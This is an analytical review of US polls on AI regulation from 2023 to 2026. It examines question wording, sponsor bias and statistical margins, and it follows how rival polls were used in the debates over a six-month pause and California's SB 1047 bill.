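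Vanderbilt tested this doubt on the same 1,006 people. First, 77% supported a dedicated team of technology experts to help federal agencies use AI and to advise them on the law. Respondents then read that some people consider government "too big and bloated" and prefer private contractors, while others think contractors serve their own financial interests. After reading this, 62% preferred government experts. Support fell from 86% to 82% among Democrats and from 65% to 44% among Republicans. The second question also introduced contractors as an alternative, so the argument about big government may not explain the whole drop.

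Republicans were much more favorable toward government when the alternative was the technology industry. The Tech Oversight Project's *By 2-to-1 margin, voters nationwide want Congress to regulate AI* (2023) reports a poll for a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Respondents chose between action by Congress and leaving AI to those companies. Republicans preferred Congress by 43% to 17% and Democrats by 42% to 22%. Congress led two to one overall but fell short of a majority because a third of respondents were undecided.

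### Too much regulation or too little

Pew Research Center (2023) asked whether people were more concerned that government "will not go far enough" in regulating chatbots or that it would go too far. In July 2023, 67% said not far enough and 31% said too far. Pew put the question only to the 3,813 respondents who had heard of ChatGPT. According to Governing, a magazine on state and local government, 39% of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats were more concerned about overreach.

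Pew's question presents both dangers equally and avoids the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever statement they are given. But it measures fear of what government will do, which is not quite the same as support for regulation. Someone who expects Congress to do nothing could choose "not far enough" while wanting only modest rules. Ipsos found a similar balance in April 2023, when 75% considered unchecked AI development the bigger risk and 21% chose regulation that slows it down.

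### Slowing down

The most widely quoted figures on the pace of AI come from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that Daniel Colson co-founded in 2023 to advocate caution about advanced AI. AIPI announced in its first release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, that it would "gauge and shape public opinion" and use polls to "pressure lawmakers to take action". YouGov collected the responses from 1,001 voters on July 18–21, 2023. This is the voter poll that WIOD reported on.

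AIPI's release reports that 72% supported slowing AI down and 8% supported speeding it up. These figures seem to come from two different questions. According to AI Impacts, 72% chose "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence", while 12% wanted to develop and deploy it more quickly. In the other question, which followed brief arguments, 82% wanted to go "slowly and deliberately" and 8% wanted to speed up. This possible mistake makes little difference to the result, and matters much less than the lack of an option for people who like the current pace.

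| Poll, 2023 | Slower (%) | Current pace (%) | Faster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July, "slowly and deliberately" | 82 | not offered | 8 |
| AI Policy Institute, July, "slow down" | 72 | not offered | 12 |
| Sentience Institute, pace is "too fast", "fine" or "too slow" | 49 | 30 | 2.5 |
| Public First, March | 33 | 39 | 11 |

*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports results from the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes toward AI, among other topics. The survey asked people to judge the current pace of AI progress, while Public First asked what should happen next. That may explain part of the difference between 49% and 33%, since a person can think AI is progressing too fast and still doubt that anyone should or could slow it.

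In all four results, 12% or fewer wanted AI to go faster, so AIPI was right that few voters wanted to speed up. Its claim that most wanted to slow down depends on leaving out the current pace as an answer option. In Public First's poll, more people chose the current pace than chose slowing down.

Data for Progress let respondents choose between a message for slowing AI and a message against slowing it. They favored slowing it by 56% to 35%, a much narrower lead than AIPI found. People who like the current pace could choose the message against slowing, which is an easier position to take than demanding more speed.

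### The six-month pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. On April 3, YouGov (2023), a commercial pollster, asked 20,810 adults about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". The question began with the statement that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, "citing fears of the 'profound risks to society and humanity'". Of the respondents, 41% strongly supported a pause, 28% somewhat supported it, and 13% opposed it.

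The question did not mention the letter's critics, and YouGov tested whether this had affected the answers. In a new poll of 1,000 adult citizens on April 7–11, it randomly assigned each respondent to one of three wordings. The first asked about the pause without giving any arguments. The second repeated the original question. The third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits". Because the assignment was random, any large difference between the groups' answers should come from the wording.

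| Poll, 2023 | What the question contained | Support (%) | Oppose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 3 | The letter and its fears | 69 | 13 |
| YouGov experiment, April 7–11 | No arguments | 57 | 22 |
| YouGov experiment, April 7–11 | The letter and its fears | 61 | 19 |
| YouGov experiment, April 7–11 | The letter, its fears and its critics | 60 | 20 |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Leaders on both sides, neutral answer offered | 51 | 25 |
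| AI Policy Institute, July | A "legally enforced" pause | 49 | 25 |

YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. The letter raised support by 4 points, and adding the critics lowered it by 1. But each wording went to only about 333 people. The standard error of the 4-point difference is

√(0.61 × 0.39 / 333 + 0.57 × 0.43 / 333) ≈ 0.038,

which gives a 95% margin of about 7.5 points even before weighting. The true effect of mentioning the letter could therefore be anything from a fall of 3 or 4 points to a rise of 11 or 12. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point effect, YouGov would have needed about 2,400 people per wording. The experiment rules out very large effects of these particular changes, and not much more.

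Support for the original wording fell from 69% to 61% between the two YouGov polls, a larger difference than any in the experiment and more than chance would normally produce. News coverage of the letter may have faded in the days between the polls. The preceding questions also differed, but respondents in the second poll had just answered questions about human extinction. Those questions would probably make a pause more attractive, so question order does not obviously explain the fall.

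Rethink Priorities found 51% support and 25% opposition later in April. Its question referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000 and also described the view of leaders who disagreed. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, suggest that this more neutral framing may explain the lower support. YouGov's experiment provides little evidence for that explanation, because support hardly changed when YouGov mentioned the critics, though the margin of error allows for an effect of several points. Rethink Priorities also used a different pool of volunteers and offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose. Comparing the two polls can't separate the effects of these differences.

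Rethink Priorities, which describes itself as an independent, nonpartisan think tank, published the poll on a forum of the effective altruism movement, where many people consider AI an extinction risk. It said the results might inform advocacy. AI Impacts warns that the decision to release a survey may depend on the results. However, Rethink Priorities' question produced less support for a pause than YouGov's did.

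In AIPI's poll, 49% supported a legally enforced pause. YouGov did not mention legal force and found 56% support for a pause in June and 58% in August. The mention of legal force may have reduced support, but AIPI also asked about "advanced" research and polled only voters. In Public First's March 2023 poll, 24% considered an outright ban on new AI research a good idea and 48% a bad one.

Vanderbilt ran a similar test of wording on a different policy, a publicly funded technology hub for AI research. Half the sample read that the hub would work on public problems, and the other half read that it would compete with big AI companies. Support was 76% in the first group and 73% in the second, a difference within the margin of error of a little over 5 points.

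### Particular rules

Specific rules often drew more support than a new agency or a pause. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes*, which covers the same July 2023 survey, reports that 76% of voters wanted AI-generated images to carry proof of their origin. Sixty-five percent supported making developers show that advanced models are safe before release (11% opposed), and 64% supported a package of licenses, safety evaluations and independent audits (13% opposed). Respondents had read brief arguments beforehand. Ipsos found higher support for licenses, 74%, in April.

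The parties were also closer on rules than on agencies. A January 2023 YouGov survey, cited in Voice of the People's *Current Polling on the Government's Role in Regulating AI*, found that 77% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans supported making companies audit their algorithms for bias. Support for regulating algorithms in decisions such as hiring and mortgage approval was 65% among Democrats and 55% among Republicans. A rule for companies may sound less like an expansion of government than an agency does, even though the government would have to enforce it.

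*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports a Public First survey from May 2024 in which respondents could say that a measure should happen now, that it wasn't necessary yet but might be later, or that it was a bad idea. The measures that majorities wanted now included clear marking of AI-generated content (66%), legal liability for companies when harm occurs (64%), and disclosure of models' training data and safety testing (60%). But 60% also agreed that government should move cautiously before creating new laws, to avoid unintended consequences, so some respondents must have both wanted new rules now and agreed that lawmakers shouldn't rush.

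Public First ran the survey in partnership with the Center for Data Innovation. The press release came from a think tank whose stated mission is to promote policies that "accelerate innovation" (ITIF's *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse* (2024)). Even with a partner of this outlook, the survey found majorities for ten new measures, which is good evidence that such majorities aren't a product of polling by groups that fear AI. Polls by Ipsos and Fox News also found such majorities, which appeared both by phone and online and among both Republicans and Democrats.

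Respondents did not simply approve of every proposal they read. In the 2024 survey, more people called a tax on AI models a bad idea (32%) than wanted it now (24%), and the same was true of more government funding for AI research (34% to 22%). Ipsos respondents were split 40% to 41% on tax breaks for companies that use AI responsibly.

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland briefs people before asking for their views, which addresses another objection to the polls, that respondents know too little to have real opinions. In its 2024 survey, it told 3,610 registered voters about AI's possible benefits, including new drugs, fewer traffic injuries and trillions of dollars in growth. Majorities then favored all seven proposals it tested for regulating deepfakes and potentially harmful AI decisions (Program for Public Consultation, 2024). A later University of Maryland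 survey found support for two of the policies within a few points of their 2024 levels of 84% and 83%. Support would probably have changed more if people had been making up their answers on the spot.

Support for regulation can be broad and stable without being a priority, so a voter may favor licensing but never choose a candidate because of it. In AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), fewer than 1% of people named AI as the most important political issue.

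### Safety rules against speed

In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness in AI, asked Americans to choose between rules for AI and faster development. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. Support was only slightly below the 82% that MITRE found in 2022, even though Gallup's question was a harder test because it mentioned a drawback of regulation.

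However, the downside of rules in Gallup's question was mild. Slower development sounds harmless to people who don't want faster AI anyway. The option with rules also included data security, which almost everyone likes, and the word "maintain" suggests keeping protections that already exist.

In 2024, Dupont and colleagues presented respondents with a more serious drawback of caution. They asked whether the US should stay at the technological frontier or develop AI responsibly, even if that meant moving more slowly and falling behind countries such as China. More respondents chose the frontier (43%) than responsible development (35%), and the rest didn't know. This is the clearest case in which the cautious option received less support.

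AIPI got the opposite result a month later. Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*, a summary of a TIME story, reports that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to racing ahead. In AIPI's question, caution meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could exploit. Public First's question had instead presented foreign rivals as a reason to move fast. Both results matched the sponsors' outlooks.

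America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked respondents the same question before and after they considered the prospect of China leading the world in AI. The share who preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits afterward. The same people answered both times, so differences in sampling can't explain the change, but some may have changed their answers because they could tell what the pollster was testing.

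*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute (AIPI) poll of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, found that 65% preferred mandatory reviews of AI and 22% preferred voluntary ones. It also found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Support for a ban on data centers was 57%, but it fell to 38% when AIPI offered standards as an alternative. Many of the ban's supporters evidently wanted some control over AI and would have accepted something less strict than a ban.

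## How the polls were used in the policy debates of 2023 and 2024

Many of the groups that quoted AI polls in the policy debates of 2023 and 2024 had commissioned the polls themselves. MITRE used its surveys to argue for AI assurance, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) used its own to push for stricter rules, and supporters and opponents of a California AI safety bill each promoted polls that favored their side. People often quoted these polls, but it is much harder to find a decision that a poll changed.

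### MITRE's case for AI assurance

MITRE presented low public trust as an obstacle to wider use of AI. In its May 2023 announcement of the National Science Foundation institute, it cited the 48% figure to show that the research was relevant, and said that most Americans did not trust AI for anything beyond streaming recommendations. That claim doesn't match MITRE's own results, in which majorities were comfortable with facial recognition on their devices and with targeted advertising. The announcement doesn't show that the 48% figure influenced the foundation, which had already awarded the money.

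When the second survey came out, Axios reported that Robbins said stronger "existing government regulation" and more investment in AI assurance could help address people's concerns. The survey offers some support for the call for investment, because 81% agreed that industry should invest more. But MITRE published no question comparing existing regulation with new regulation, so "existing" was Robbins's own addition. Axios took the results as a sign of "growing support" for regulation, although support had barely changed since 2022.

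Some of the press coverage questioned MITRE's motives. Al-Sibai, in *Almost Three Quarters of Americans Distrust Artificial Intelligence*, a story on the first survey for the technology site Futurism, called it a major caveat that MITRE seemed to be "all-in on AI". She quoted Robbins's statement that AI could "radically boost efficiency and productivity in many fields". An organization that only wanted to promote AI would have little reason to publicize that fewer than half of Americans consider it safe. MITRE, however, was also promoting a remedy for low trust, so the finding suited it. (The story's headline is wrong too. About half of respondents didn't agree that AI was safe, and the figures near three-quarters were for specific worries such as deepfakes.)

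In a June 2023 filing to a federal agency, MITRE (2023) described itself as free of commercial pressure, saying that it sells no commercial products, has no shareholders and may not lobby. That rules out a profit motive, but MITRE could still have an institutional interest. In the same filing, it recommended that government fund better testing, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and the sharing of AI incidents. MITRE already ran an incident-sharing program and was setting up an AI assurance laboratory.

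### The 82% and MITRE's plan for regulation

In June 2023, Eris, Robbins and three colleagues published *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security*, which explained how they thought government should regulate AI. MITRE proposed different measures for three situations:

- For AI built into a larger product, developers would have to write an "assurance case" before deployment. This is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use.
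- For people who use AI to cause harm, the law would require records that investigators can audit, and penalties would rise with the harm.
- For AI that acts on its own, government would strengthen critical infrastructure against attack and fund research on AI alignment, which aims to keep systems from developing or carrying out dangerous goals.

The paper proposed that existing regulators do most of the enforcing. It opposed a single federal agency to regulate and license AI, on the grounds that AI would soon be part of most technology and regulators who already know an industry can judge its risks better. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, could extend its rules for medical software. The paper also opposed limits on computing power, because new techniques reduce the amount developers need and because limits that only some countries enforced could help America's adversaries.

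The Future of Life Institute had recommended nearly the opposite on both points two months earlier, calling for national AI agencies and regulated access to computing power.

None of the paper's 20 endnotes cites the MITRE–Harris survey, which would not have helped the argument much. In that survey, 82% agreed with a statement that named no regulator, so the result was as consistent with creating a new agency as with MITRE's plan to strengthen existing ones. Other polls found 50–70% support for a new federal agency, but most asked only whether people favored or opposed one, so they don't show whether people would prefer it to MITRE's plan. A fair test would describe both arrangements and ask people to choose.

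Even that question wouldn't settle the dispute over computing power, because a poll can show whether people like the idea of limits but not whether governments could enforce them abroad.

In its advice for whichever administration won the 2024 election, MITRE again expressed interest in public trust. ExecutiveGov's *New MITRE Document Proposes AI Regulatory Framework for Next US Administration* quotes MITRE as calling for a balance of "security, ethical considerations, and public trust".

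### Federal agencies and Congress

MITRE cited neither its own surveys nor any other poll in its June 2023 filing to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), although the filing would have been a natural place to quote its surveys. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, had asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. One of its questions was whether audits and certifications were valuable mostly because they promote trust. MITRE answered that they should both promote trust and change how companies work, and that different groups tolerate different levels of risk. It again recommended relying on existing regulators.

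*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) set out NTIA's conclusions in March 2024. Its executive summary and introduction mention no poll, but they describe the more than 1,440 comments NTIA received. About 1,250 came from individuals and 175 from organizations, nearly half of which were in industry. People who write to a regulator are even less typical of the public than people who join survey panels, but NTIA was looking for arguments and expertise, which a poll can't provide. The report recommended independent evaluations of high-risk AI and more capacity to handle risks that cut across industries. It left open whether this capacity should sit in existing agencies or new ones.

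Advocates cited polls in the congressional debate over AI regulation. On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified at a Senate hearing on the subject. The same day, the Tech Oversight Project issued a press release titled with a line from his testimony, *My worst fear is that we cause significant harm to the world* (2023). It promoted the poll in which voters preferred regulation by Congress to leaving AI to tech companies by two to one, and only 15% thought regulation would stifle innovation. The release is evidence that campaigners used a poll to press senators, but it is not evidence that any senator relied on the poll.

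### The AI Policy Institute

AIPI made polling its main tool for influencing policy. It gave its first poll to Axios as an exclusive in August 2023. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) led with bipartisan support for federal regulation, reported that 82% of voters didn't trust tech executives to regulate AI, and noted that policy consensus is rare in a polarized electorate. AIPI itself concluded that policymakers had to legislate if they didn't want to be "out of touch with Americans", according to a summary by the Benton Institute (2023), a nonprofit that follows communications policy.

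In *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, AIPI said it planned to use polls to build relationships with lawmakers and become known as an expert on AI safety. It argued that majority support for slowing AI down gave politicians a reason to back it. But it acknowledged that AI was less important to voters than other issues, which weakens that reason.

After senators published a roadmap for AI policy in 2024, the AI Policy Institute's (AIPI's) *New Poll* reported that more than three-quarters of voters preferred mandatory safety measures and government oversight to self-regulation by AI companies. When respondents ranked the roadmap's priorities, however, the most popular was keeping AI out of the hands of America's adversaries, chosen by 67%. AIPI and Encode Justice, a youth-led campaign group, also polled Californians. In *Poll Finds Majority of Californians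 Back Safeguards on AI Usage*, AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, said the state legislature had a responsibility to lead on AI policy.

Other advocates kept using AIPI's numbers for years. The *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, listed AIPI's summer 2023 finding that 72% wanted to slow AI down. It also cited a January 2024 AIPI poll in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large".

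### Rival polls on California's SB 1047

The clearest case of competing polls came in 2024, over the California bill SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and Encode Justice was one of its three official sponsors. The bill applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to put safeguards in place and test whether such a model could cause critical harm, for example by helping someone attack the power grid or make a biological weapon. The state attorney general could have sued developers who failed to meet these requirements.

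Much of the AI industry opposed the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) noted that descriptions of it ranged from "light-touch" to "authoritarian", partly because some people misrepresented its text. Few voters would have known the details, so most respondents probably judged the bill by what the pollster told them.

In May, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) found 77% support. Respondents read that companies would test their most powerful systems for catastrophic risks and add "reasonable safeguards" if they found any. They read no argument against the proposal and nothing about its costs. The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, reported that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, another of the bill's sponsors, commissioned the poll. Binder selected 800 likely voters from the state's voter file and reached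 them by phone, email and text. This is a better method than using a volunteer panel, but it doesn't correct for a one-sided question.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, promoted a poll with the opposite slant. Rosenblatt (2024) reported in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* that 28% of likely voters supported the bill and 46% opposed it. His firm, Bold Decision, first told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. It then said that the bill would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and could fine "small startup companies" tens of millions of dollars for not following "orders from state bureaucrats". It added that some people thought such rules would drive companies and jobs out of the state. The question did not mention safety tests or any danger from AI.

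The part about startups was especially misleading. At the time, the bill's $100 million threshold was above the estimated training cost of any known model, as The American Prospect pointed out. The Chamber replied that the question used language directly from the bill. Wiener called it a "push poll" and said, "It describes a made-up bill no one is authoring." (Strictly speaking, a push poll is campaign calling disguised as research. This was a real survey with a loaded question.)

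AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), conducted in July, told respondents that supporters of the bill feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that opponents feared red tape, an exodus of companies and harm to small developers. Of the respondents, 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it. AIPI's description didn't mention that the bill would create a new state body. When AIPI asked about that body separately, 53% supported it, while 74% supported requiring safety measures. The national polls showed a similar gap.

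After critics objected to its earlier polls, AIPI wrote a new one with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI. The September question mentioned the new state board and the attorney general's power to sue. It also included a concern shared by many of the bill's opponents, that it could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies. Of those polled, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

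| Poll, 2024 | Sample | Arguments in the question | Support (%) | Oppose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May 18–22 | 800 likely voters | For the bill only | 77 | – |
| AIPI, July 9 | 1,000 Californians | Both sides | 59 | 20 |
| Rosenblatt, August 9–12 | 1,005 likely voters | Against the bill only | 28 | 46 |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September 13–14 | 1,018 likely voters | Both sides, wording agreed with a critic | 62 | 25 |

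The dash marks a figure that Binder's summary does not give.

Differences in sampling can't plausibly account for the gap between Rosenblatt's poll and the September poll. Both pollsters questioned about 1,000 likely voters online. Combining their reported margins of error gives a margin for the difference of

√(3.1² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.7 points,

and the two levels of support were 34 points apart. Rosenblatt also offered a neutral answer, which 26% chose, but even if all of them had counted as supporters, the total would have been only 54%. A month of news coverage may have moved some people. Most of the gap almost certainly comes from what respondents read.

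The September poll is the best evidence on what Californians thought of the bill once they had heard about it, because a critic had a say in the wording. It also shows that support was weaker than AIPI's headline suggests. The bill led by 37 points on the first question. When respondents considered a fuller set of arguments, they sided with its supporters by 26 points (54% to 28%). When AIPI named well-known people on each side, such as the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton in favor and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi against, the lead fell to 15 points. The questions differed, so the drop doesn't measure how many people changed their minds, but a harder campaign against the bill would probably have reduced its support.

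The polls also disagreed about whether California should regulate AI at all. Rosenblatt's respondents preferred federal policy to state policy by 51% to 25%. In July, AIPI asked whether California should lead on regulation or avoid "harsh regulations", and 57% chose the first and 16% the second. On the question written with Ball, about what California should do if Congress remained inactive, 47% wanted the state to take the lead and 34% wanted to leave regulation to the federal government. A voter could consistently prefer a federal law and still want California to act if there isn't one.

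### Who quoted the California polls

The Chamber got its poll into Politico's California newsletter shortly before the legislature's final votes. According to The American Prospect, the Chamber did not publish the full questions at first, so early readers saw the 46% opposition without the question's wording. The newsletter mentioned that other polls had found very different results. By then AIPI had polled three times and found support at 59% in July, 65% in early August and 70% later that month.

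Supporters of SB 1047 also quoted the polls that favored it. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) described the 59% support in AIPI's poll as "overwhelming support". After the state Senate passed the bill, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, said that polls had repeatedly shown "overwhelming, bipartisan support", but gave no figure. Among Republicans, support was 73% in Binder's one-sided poll but 44% in AIPI's July poll, where 33% were opposed.

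Wiener's office also said that tech workers were even more likely than the general public to support the bill. AIPI's *New Poll*, released in July, found 64% support among tech workers and 59% among all respondents. The margin of error was 5.2 points for the full sample and would be larger for a subgroup such as tech workers, so the 5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

In August, AIPI used a poll to oppose the AI company Anthropic's proposed changes to the bill. Colson said in AIPI's release that there was an "undeniable public mandate" for the existing version, including its new regulatory division. That claim was too strong, because about a third of respondents in AIPI's own July survey had been unsure about the division. The legislature later amended the bill to address many of Anthropic's concerns.

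While Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, one of the bill's sponsors commissioned a national YouGov poll. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that 80% of registered voters wanted him to sign it. The release doesn't give the wording of the question. In July, AIPI presented both sides to Californians before asking, and 52% wanted Newsom to sign, 14% wanted a veto and 34% weren't sure.

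### Whether the polls changed the outcome

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) did not mention public opinion. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but said that regulation had to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

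The sponsors responded to the veto by citing the polls again, as in Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024).

Favorable polls were not enough to save the bill, but polls may still have had some influence. A governor explaining a veto has little reason to mention a poll in favor of signing, and politicians can read polls without quoting them. The Chamber's poll may have reassured Newsom that a veto was safe, but there is no direct evidence of this. He also faced other pressure. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had urged him to veto the bill, Pelosi had publicly opposed it, and AI investors had hired lobbyists with ties to him.

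Votes in the legislature don't show a clear effect of polling either. The state Senate passed an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 and the final version by 29 to 9, so opposition among senators grew even as support in AIPI's polls rose over the summer. But the bill changed between the two votes and the industry campaigned hard against it, so it might have lost more votes without the favorable polls.

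One result from AIPI's July survey suggests why a politician might have felt free to ignore the majority. Asked how they would react if their state representative supported the bill, 47% of respondents said it would make no difference, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for that person, and 16% said less likely.

Senator Scott Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which required the largest AI companies to disclose their safety plans and report serious incidents. His office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* credited the bill's contents to the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto. The legislature passed the bill, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and Newsom signed it late that month, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).
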